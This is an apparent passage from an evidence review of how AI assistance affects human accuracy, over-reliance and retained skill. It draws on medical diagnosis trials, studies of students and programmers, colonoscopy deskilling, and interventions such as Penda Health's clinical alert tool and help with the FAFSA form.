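Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a similar design with skin conditions. They had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them answers from an AI system called CORA, with links to medical sources, and let them change their own answers. The table lists the four diagnostic trials. Scoring differed between trials, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

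| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

In Everett's trial, the difference between doctors with AI and AI alone could be due to chance. The figure for CORA alone can be calculated from the published counts of when each was right.

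### Under-reliance and over-reliance

*Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right, and *over-reliance* means accepting advice that is wrong. A user can do both, and an average score doesn't show how often she does each.

Let a be the share of cases in which the user is wrong and the AI is right, and r the share of those cases in which she accepts its answer. Let b be the share in which she is right and the AI is wrong, and o the share of those in which she gives way. Advice then changes her accuracy by about

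a × r − b × o

In Chanda and colleagues' trial, the doctor was wrong and CORA right in 171 of 736 decisions (23.2%), and the doctor accepted CORA's answer in 64.3% of them. The doctor was right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions (6.5%), and gave way in 35.4%. The gain was therefore

0.232 × 0.643 − 0.065 × 0.354 ≈ 0.126

or 12.6 percentage points. In another six decisions, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one although CORA had been right, which brings the gain down to the 11.8 points that the researchers observed.

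These doctors made more mistakes through under-reliance than over-reliance. They rejected good advice 61 times and accepted bad advice 17 times. Over-reliance may still be at least as serious for patients, because a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis on a machine's advice harms someone she would otherwise have treated properly. When she rejects good advice and misses a diagnosis she would have missed anyway, the patient is no worse off than if she had received no advice.

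The links to sources made doctors more willing to follow CORA, whether or not it was right. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when CORA's wrong answer seemed well supported, compared with 23 of 25 when it did not. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged whether the sources supported the answer, so some may have approved of a source because they already found the answer convincing. Still, a citation helps only a user who can tell whether the source supports the claim.

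On these questions, delegation would have beaten empowerment. If the doctors had copied CORA's answer every time, they would have been right in 87.5% of decisions instead of 82.6%. By using their own judgement, they avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but got 67 questions wrong that CORA had got right.

Doctors who always knew when to accept the model's answer would have beaten both. A doctor who accepted CORA's answer only when it was right would have scored 94%. In the kidney trial, the same calculation gives roughly 91%, well above GPT-5's 77%. So doctors knew things that the models did not. An empowerment strategy could in principle use that knowledge, but these doctors could not tell well enough when to trust themselves over the model.

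This gets harder as models improve. If an AI makes only one mistake in a hundred cases that the user would have avoided, she loses more by rejecting two good suggestions than she can save by catching that mistake. She might then do best to follow the AI every time, but she can only know that if someone has measured how often it is right. Researchers could measure this for CORA because they had an answer key. People who approve an AI system's work often have none, and a model that is usually right can still be wrong in the cases that matter most.

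### When pairs beat the better partner

The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. They trailed the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), enough to move a performer from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

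The average combines two different results. Pairs tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Since a pair's performance depends on when the person relies on the AI, we would expect this pattern if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

Pairing reduced performance in tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image or making a diagnosis. Pairs did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, though far fewer experiments covered these. One likely reason is that a writer can keep a good paragraph from the model and rewrite a bad one, while someone choosing between two diagnoses has to pick one. A writer can also see most of what is wrong with a draft by reading it.

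The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's. Since then AI has overtaken people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human-AI pairs will now do worse than the AI alone more often, even while people gain more from its help than they used to.

### Where AI help clearly worked

Some of the largest gains have gone to people with less skill. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which those with an AI model made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without it 32.4% of the time. In one case, 85% of the students with AI found the right answer and none of the others did. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in a lower-middle-income country, where, after a course on how to use AI, doctors scored 71.4%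 with it and 42.6% without it.

The same has happened at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they gained access to an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but slightly worse.

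These people were less skilled than their colleagues, but they were not laypeople. A medical student who doesn't recognise a rare disease still knows to include a blood test result in the question, and can check whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms. Bean and colleagues' participants had less of this knowledge, and they gained nothing. AI help may therefore be most useful to people in the middle, who can use an answer they couldn't have found themselves. The evidence for this is limited. Bentegeac and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on a doctor's experience or specialty, but their trial was too small to rule that out.

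The interface also differed. The support tool automatically suggested replies during the chat, and the kidney and skin doctors saw the AI's answer without requesting it, so users didn't need to ask a good question. This works when the software already has the relevant facts, such as a customer's messages or a patient's file. A member of the public with a stomach ache has no such file, so either she has to describe her symptoms well or the model has to prompt her for the details.

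Written cases make both doctors and AI look more capable than they are, because somebody has already decided which facts to include. When 16 Kenyan clinics tried AI advice with real patients, treatment failures did not fall significantly, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most of these studies measured only *assisted performance*, or how well people do a task while the AI is helping.

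Feedback may be the most important difference. A support agent who sends a customer a bad suggestion usually hears within minutes that it didn't work. After a few weeks she has seen hundreds of suggestions succeed or fail, and can learn which kinds to trust. Participants in the medical trials each judged a handful of cases and didn't find out along the way whether the AI had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust it. Feedback is also poor for many decisions people hope AI will improve. The results of regulating a new technology, for example, may take years to appear, and even then may not show whether the advice was good.

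## Whether AI help leaves lasting skill

A person can do a task better with AI and then, partly because of that help, do it worse once the AI is gone. *Retained skill* is how well she does the task later without the AI. Most workplace trials measure only assisted performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large experiment with Alibaba's customer-service agents, leaves learning and deskilling to future research. AI companies' usage logs cover far more people, but they don't show whether anyone could later do the task alone, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out.

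To measure retained skill, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. They have found that skill declined in some settings and improved in others, depending largely on whether people used the AI to understand the work or to avoid doing it.

### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam on very similar problems without AI, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

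The researchers assigned about 50 classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The rest had a tutor that ran on the same model. Its instructions were to give hints rather than answers, and they included the correct solution and common mistakes.

| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
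| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI in practice, but 17% lower on the exam. The exam loss was about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The tutor's hints prevented this loss, but although the tutor more than doubled practice scores, its students did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

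The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes mostly lowered students' practice scores and had little clear effect on the matching exam problems. This suggests that it did not simply teach students wrong methods. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

Students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Students who misjudge their learning in this way have no reason to change how they use AI.

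### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, tested 52 people who already programmed in Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

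The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it. They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check code written by an AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

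| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
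| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Still, the table suggests that having the AI write code does not by itself prevent learning. The two people with the highest scores had the AI write their code, then spent a few more minutes asking about it.

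The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned, not how much they would remember months later. In an early pilot, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a proper comparison. Employers who ask trainees to practise without AI may have the same difficulty.

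### Larger and longer studies

The loss also appears with a newer model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, some participants could use GPT-5, which already had the answers, while solving 11 problems, and others worked alone. Everyone then tried three more problems without AI. Those who had been given AI earlier solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others.

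Most people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%, though the groups had done about equally well on a test at the start. People who had asked for answers also skipped more problems. They may have lost motivation rather than skill. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and some may have seen little point in solving problems themselves after the AI had been doing it for them.

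These sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, comparing how their scores changed as they took up AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, according to To Vima. But within six months their scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20%. Scores on the two big entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

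About 80% of the AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI was doing the work. These users accounted for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as their classmates lost little, and The Decoder reports that they had not been better students beforehand.

Students in this study chose whether to use AI. One who was losing interest in school might have started using AI for that reason, and her marks would have fallen anyway. A drop of a fifth is also surprisingly large. But a study by Rismanchian and colleagues, described by FutureEd, found a similar pattern. After ChatGPT's release, students using the online mathematics program ALEKS did worse on word problems in supervised exams and better on them when unsupervised. A general decline would not explain this, because their results on graphing problems, which are harder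 to hand to a chatbot, did not get worse.

Easier access to AI help may increase the loss of skill. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked for it did worse once they no longer had it.

People with a strong reason to learn may be an exception. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Most users who showed signs of using AI while practicing improved more slowly than those who didn't, but this pattern did not hold among users who had qualified for major contests that forbid AI. The contests may have motivated these users to learn, or those who qualified may already have been using AI well.

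### Doctors who already have the skill

AI help may keep students from gaining a skill, and it could also cause experienced workers to lose one, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but did not use it for every patient.

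*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, based on 1,443 procedures, was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared the two periods without random assignment, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the change. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, doctors would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill hadn't declined.

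A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the last figure was no better than the first after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

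Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they were tested, while the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The trial doesn't rule out a real loss either, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

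Trainees may even benefit from AI help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and compared them retrospectively.

### Where people kept what they learned

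Some of the clearest gains come from a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). The trial offered after-school English sessions to a randomly chosen half of the students, aged about 15, who had asked to take part. Students in the sessions met twice a week for six weeks in 2024 and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept students on task and supplied an opening prompt that made the AI act as a tutor, but they did not give lessons.

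On a pencil-and-paper test, students who were offered the sessions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than students who were not. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The widely quoted gain of 0.31 comes from the full pencil-and-paper test, which included questions about AI and computers. These figures measure the effect of being offered the sessions, and students attended 72% of them on average.

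De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That conversion assumes students gain only about 0.16 standard deviations in an ordinary year, so the comparison partly reflects how slowly they usually progress. The control group received no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Only 64% of the students offered the sessions took the final test, compared with 50% of the control group, but the gain remained positive when the researchers allowed for the missed tests.

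AI tutors have also done well against good human teaching. In a university physics course, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students solve problems instead of just listening. Students with the AI tutor learned more in less time, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three trials with 281 medical students and found that AI coaches taught surgical skills at least as well as human experts.

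Developers designed those systems to teach, but an ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. That group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, although cheating might explain up to a third of the gain. A week later, the ChatGPT group was still 0.27 standard deviations ahead.

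About half of those who used ChatGPT mainly had it explain things, and about a third had it do the work. The second group wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's while they had AI, but did no better than the control group when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had asked for explanations kept more of their gain on the test.

Both the AI group and the control group spent about 33 minutes on the task, because they had little else to do. Many of the Chinese students, by contrast, used AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes themselves warn that AI could make each minute of study more productive and still reduce learning if students study for less time.

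They also pooled their results with those of other randomised experiments, 13 in all, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. Many of the experiments tested carefully built tutors, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when people use AI however they like.

There is less evidence from the workplace. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond kept some of their gains when the AI was down, which suggests that they had learned from its recommendations. By contrast, in a study by Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not after losing it.

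### Why an early answer prevents learning

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know whether she makes money on tinned fish. If she works it out herself, she has to decide which costs to count, which shows her what she doesn't understand. She also has to remember how to divide the rent among her goods, and recalling the method makes it easier to recall next time, which psychologists call *retrieval practice*. When she discovers that she forgot the tins she never sold, she learns exactly what to correct. If an AI calculates the profit for her at the start, she does none of this, and the calculation may look so obvious on the screen that she thinks she could have done it.

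Even failed attempts can help people learn. *DIY productive failure* reports that students in a large university biology course did better when they tried problems before being taught the method, even compared with students in a well-designed active class. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably explains why they did much better on questions about errors.

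But some difficulties teach nothing useful. In a pilot, several programmers without AI spent their time struggling with basic Python that had nothing to do with Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints for those parts. ChatGPT may have helped the American undergraduates for a similar reason. They spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching, and the test was about the subject, not drafting. An AI that takes over drafting leaves more time to learn about gene editing, but it would be bad for someone learning to write.

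Most of these experiments used older models, with GPT-4 in Turkey and Nigeria and GPT-4o for the programmers and the American undergraduates. Better models won't necessarily leave people with more skill. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between model versions. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on the Turkish practice problems, but students would have even less reason to work the problems out themselves. Shen and Tamkin also expect less learning from newer coding agents, because programmers who had to write a question for the chatbot often reread the task and thought about what to ask.

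### Whether lost skill matters if the AI stays

Many people see little harm in losing a skill that a machine can supply. One software developer interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) made the usual comparison with calculators. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and hardly any of them suffer for it. People also depend on one another for most skills. Someone who can't repair a boiler calls a plumber, which leaves her more time for work she does better. On this view, what the Trio quiz measured may never matter, because programmers who have AI at work will continue to have it.

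This argument is strong where people can easily tell whether the result is good, as the owner of a boiler can tell whether the house is warm. A calculator is even more reliable, and its user still has to decide what to calculate. An AI model can make that decision too, and it can make mistakes that only someone with the skill would notice.

AI outages are a strong reason to keep a skill mainly when the work can't wait. A shopkeeper can usually wait an hour for her AI to come back, but a surgeon or a pilot can't. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

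A more common problem is checking work while the AI is running. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) warns that people who move from doing a task to supervising a machine may struggle to make sense of its output and spot its errors. Better models make fewer errors, but people also give them more to do. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per task and people give it ten times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes stays the same, but people have to find them in ten times as much work.

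People also need skill to decide when to disagree with the AI. Even the trained doctors in the kidney and skin trials often misjudged when to follow it. Someone who had never learned to diagnose could have judged its advice by little more than how convincing it sounded.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. A company might need only a few engineers who can find faults in AI-written code, and they may not need to remember the exact commands. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for this reason, and tested whether people understood the code and could find errors in it. But today's experts learned much of this by doing the simple jobs that companies now give to AI. A company that wants such engineers in ten years may have to let its beginners do some of those jobs by hand, even though the AI could finish them sooner.

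## What turns access into use, and whether AI can supply it

Most people with free access to expertise drop out early in the conversion chain, before the quality of the help can matter. Researchers have tried many ways to get more of them to start and persist. Reminders and other cheap methods usually had little effect once they were used with large numbers of people. The methods that worked best had someone else do part of the work. AI models can do much of that work at very low cost, and people already use them far more than they ever used free courses.

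### Help with a form

American students must fill in a long government form, the FAFSA, to get federal money for college, and many who would qualify never complete it. Families might not know what aid they could get, or they might find the form too much trouble. Eric Bettinger and colleagues tested both explanations with the tax preparation company H&R Block in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012).

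The experiment took place in H&R Block's offices, where low- and middle-income families had just supplied many of the figures the form requires. For a randomly chosen group, the tax preparer used those figures to fill in much of the form, asked for the rest and told the family how much aid to expect, which took about ten minutes in all. A second group got the aid estimate but had to do the form themselves, and a control group got neither.

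Families who got only the estimate did no better than the control group. Among families who got help with the form, 42% of high-school seniors enrolled in college, compared with 34% in the control group. Within three years, 36% of these students had completed two years of college, compared with 28% of the control group.

The estimate was personal and concerned a large sum of money, so it is hard to think of more useful information. But families who received it still had to find an evening at home to fill in the form, while the others left the office with most of the work done.

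### Reminders and planning prompts at scale

A text message costs far less than ten minutes with a tax preparer. In *Nudging at Scale*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues (2019) tested whether messages could get students to apply for aid, in two randomised campaigns that reached more than 800,000 people. Similar messages had worked in smaller, local programmes, but Bird and colleagues found no effect on aid or college enrolment in the large campaigns, overall or in any subgroup.

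J-PAL's *The effect of nudges on federal student aid take-up* suggests that students may have ignored the national campaign's messages because they had no personal connection with the sender. The wording does not seem to have been the problem, since different messages stressed the benefits of applying, suggested that applying was normal, or helped students plan when to do it. Whether the messages came by post, email or text made no difference.

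Offering one-to-one advice in some of the messages did not help either. An offer of advice is another form of access, since the student still has to reply, arrange a time and turn up, whereas at H&R Block the adviser was already sitting across the desk.

Prompts have also disappointed in MOOCs. In a study of 60,000 students, asking people to plan their studying raised completion by up to 29% among committed students who were fluent in English, according to Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020). René Kizilcec and colleagues then tried five such exercises in pre-course surveys from 2016 to 2019, with 269,169 students in 247 courses, according to *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*.

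Kizilcec and colleagues reported in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* that the planning exercises made students more active in the first few weeks but did not raise the share who finished. They concluded that moving from a few courses to many can make the average effect ten times smaller. For example, 15.4% of people who said they intended to finish a Harvard or MIT course in 2017–18 did so. A 29% relative increase would have raised that to about 20%, but an increase a tenth as large would have raised it to less than 16%.

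One kind of exercise, which asked students to think about how a course related to their own values, did raise completion in developing countries, but only in courses where students from those countries had been finishing less often than others. The researchers had little success using machine learning to predict which courses would have such a gap and which exercise would suit each student. Today's AI models could easily write a different message to every student, but someone would still have to know which students a message would help.

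Reminders can increase activity. *Digital Choice Architecture* describes a 2023 study in which personalised reminders raised students' clicks on course materials from 415 to 778 in one subject and from 304 to 446 in another. But clicking is an early step, and the early steps were also the ones that improved in the MOOCs. A plan made before a course begins may help a student get through the first week, but it doesn't make later problem sets easier.

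### Advice inside a clinic's software

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. In February 2024 it gave them an AI tool that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of these cases, rated 85 of the tool's responses at least four out of five, and judged none harmful. But clinicians often ignored correct advice.

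Penda then redesigned the tool so clinicians didn't have to ask for its help. It checked the record whenever the clinician finished an important part, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked a moderate concern that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red alert covered the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

Penda had to work out when the alerts should appear. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and felt awkward about taking it back. Clinicians also learned to ignore red alerts when there were too many, so Penda stopped the tool from requiring medical history that its clinics did not normally collect.

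From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics saw the alerts. For the other half, the software generated the same alerts but hid them, so the researchers could count how many visits in each group ended with a red problem still in the record. At first the share hardly differed, at 35–40% in both groups, even though the clinicians who saw the alerts had to acknowledge every red one.

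Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software had become slow and that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the advice came too late. Penda sped up the software, and colleagues who used the tool well began coaching the others. Managers also told clinicians how often they left red problems unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red problem fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

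Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated a sample of the records. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance, but the later ones probably were not. This suggests that coaching mattered. However, the coaching began at about the same time as the software got faster, and clinicians had also had a month to get used to the tool, so the study can't separate their effects. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

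Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool raised a red alert on its first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but not among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw them may have become better at medicine, or only better at writing notes that didn't trigger alerts. Korom and colleagues did not test which by removing the tool. The clinicians who left the most problems unresolved had gotten worse again by the end of the study, and may have stopped paying attention.

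A second trial of the same tool later in 2025 found no significant fall in treatment failures, and it shows how much still depended on the clinician. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified.

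### Ordering the remedies

These remedies can be put in a rough order by how much of the work they leave to the person.

| Remedy | Example | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Estimate of student aid | No measurable effect | Very low |
| Reminders and prompts | Student-aid messages, MOOC planning exercises | No effect on enrolment or course completion | Very low |
| Encouragement | Paid news quizzes in Beijing | 23% later bought uncensored access, against under 1% of the control group | Up to US$10 a student in prizes |
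| Human support | Helpers for an AI reading tutor | One to four extra minutes of use a week | Staff time every week |
| Defaults | Timetabled library visits in Bangalore | 81% of children visited each month, but their language scores did not improve | Low where a timetable already exists |
| Doing the task | Filling in the student-aid form | College enrolment up 8 percentage points | About ten minutes of a trained person's time |

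The order is only approximate, because the studies measured different outcomes in different people. Information works when a missing fact is the only obstacle. Telling former students in Malawi the facts about HIV treatment immediately corrected what many of them believed, but information did nothing for the H&R Block families, who also had to fill in a form.

Results vary most for human support. Helpers in the AI tutoring trials added only a few minutes of practice a week, while a single short meeting with a tax preparer changed whether students went to college. The preparer could finish the task, but the helper could only sit with the child during it. Coaching at Penda falls somewhere in between, since it supported people who were already at work and whose managers could see the results.

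Defaults are good at getting people to start. Penda's first tool ran only when someone clicked and missed about 40% of visits, while the second checked every eligible record automatically. But a default can't make people use something enough, as the Bangalore libraries showed, or act on what they see.

How much help achieves also depends on the task. Help with the aid form probably worked so well partly because a helper could complete it for the family, who did not have to learn a skill. Someone who wants to learn statistics has to do the learning themselves, even with help.

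Until recently, the stronger remedies also tended to cost the most because they needed a trained person's time. AI has changed this. In the second Penda trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, not including coaching and software design.

### How AI differs from earlier free resources

A library, a lecture video and a website all require the user to find the right part and understand its vocabulary. The seventh-grader who was told to "isolate the variable" couldn't look the phrase up in her mathematics program, but she could ask an AI model what it meant, and ask again if the answer confused her. The model could then explain it using her own problem.

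People increasingly describe their own circumstances to AI models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to provide their full histories. By early 2026, these users were sharing feelings, statements or reflections in roughly a fifth of conversations, up from a few per cent three years earlier. Between individual users' first three active months and their last three, the share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points.

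This matters for the step of asking well. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all contained a request too, and that the personal details usually made the request answerable. One Nigerian user, for example, explained that an online seller had taken a large payment and gone silent, then asked what to do. No free course covers that, and the user would have to give a search engine much less detail and would get a more general answer. Still, users who tell a story may leave out the facts that matter, as the medical trials showed.

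An AI model can also give advice without being asked. Chatbots mostly respond to questions, but Penda's tool interrupted clinicians to flag errors they had not noticed. This could help with false beliefs that people hold too confidently to check. The software needs access to a record of what the person is doing, such as a patient's medical record. Few people's everyday decisions are written down in a form that software could check, and many people would not want them to be.

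Finally, a model can act for the user, which none of the earlier free resources could do. Given a family's tax return, it could fill in most of an aid form, as the tax preparer did.

People have responded to these differences by taking up ChatGPT faster, and using it more often, than earlier online courses. ChatGPT reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, less than three years after its release, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT*, which draws on OpenAI's data. Harvard and MIT's courses on edX attracted 5.6 million learners in almost six years. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This comes to around 25 messages per user each week, whereas visitors to MIT OpenCourseWare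 had averaged 1.4 visits each in ten years.

The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because a MOOC is useful only to someone who wants to study, while people also use ChatGPT for other things, such as writing birthday messages. About a tenth of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages involve tutoring. That is 250 million messages a day, which is probably far more tuition than MOOCs ever provided. It is also an average of only two or three messages a week per user, and presumably some students send hundreds while most people send none.

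### Who uses AI

Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely with who is asked. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report that 92.7% of the 2,002 British adults they surveyed in December 2025 had used a chatbot. From their figures, about 68% of the whole sample used one at least weekly. They also cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, in which 58% of people had used one and 35% did so weekly.

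The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but recruited it from an online panel in which 89% of people rated their digital skills as good or very good. Such panels can overstate AI use. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, while 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025 and a fifth had never heard of it.

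Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chat models. Many expected learning to use AI to be slow and unpleasant and had nobody to show them how, though they were not opposed to it. One had been waiting for her younger sister to teach her. She could have asked ChatGPT how to use it at any hour and as often as she needed, but she would have had to open it first.

Others may have been right to see little use for AI. In an accompanying survey of 230 people, those who didn't use chat models were over four times as likely as users to list physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to list caring for others. Non-users also tended to be less educated and to live in rural areas more often than users. Developers who rely on existing users' conversations to learn what people want will learn little about these needs.

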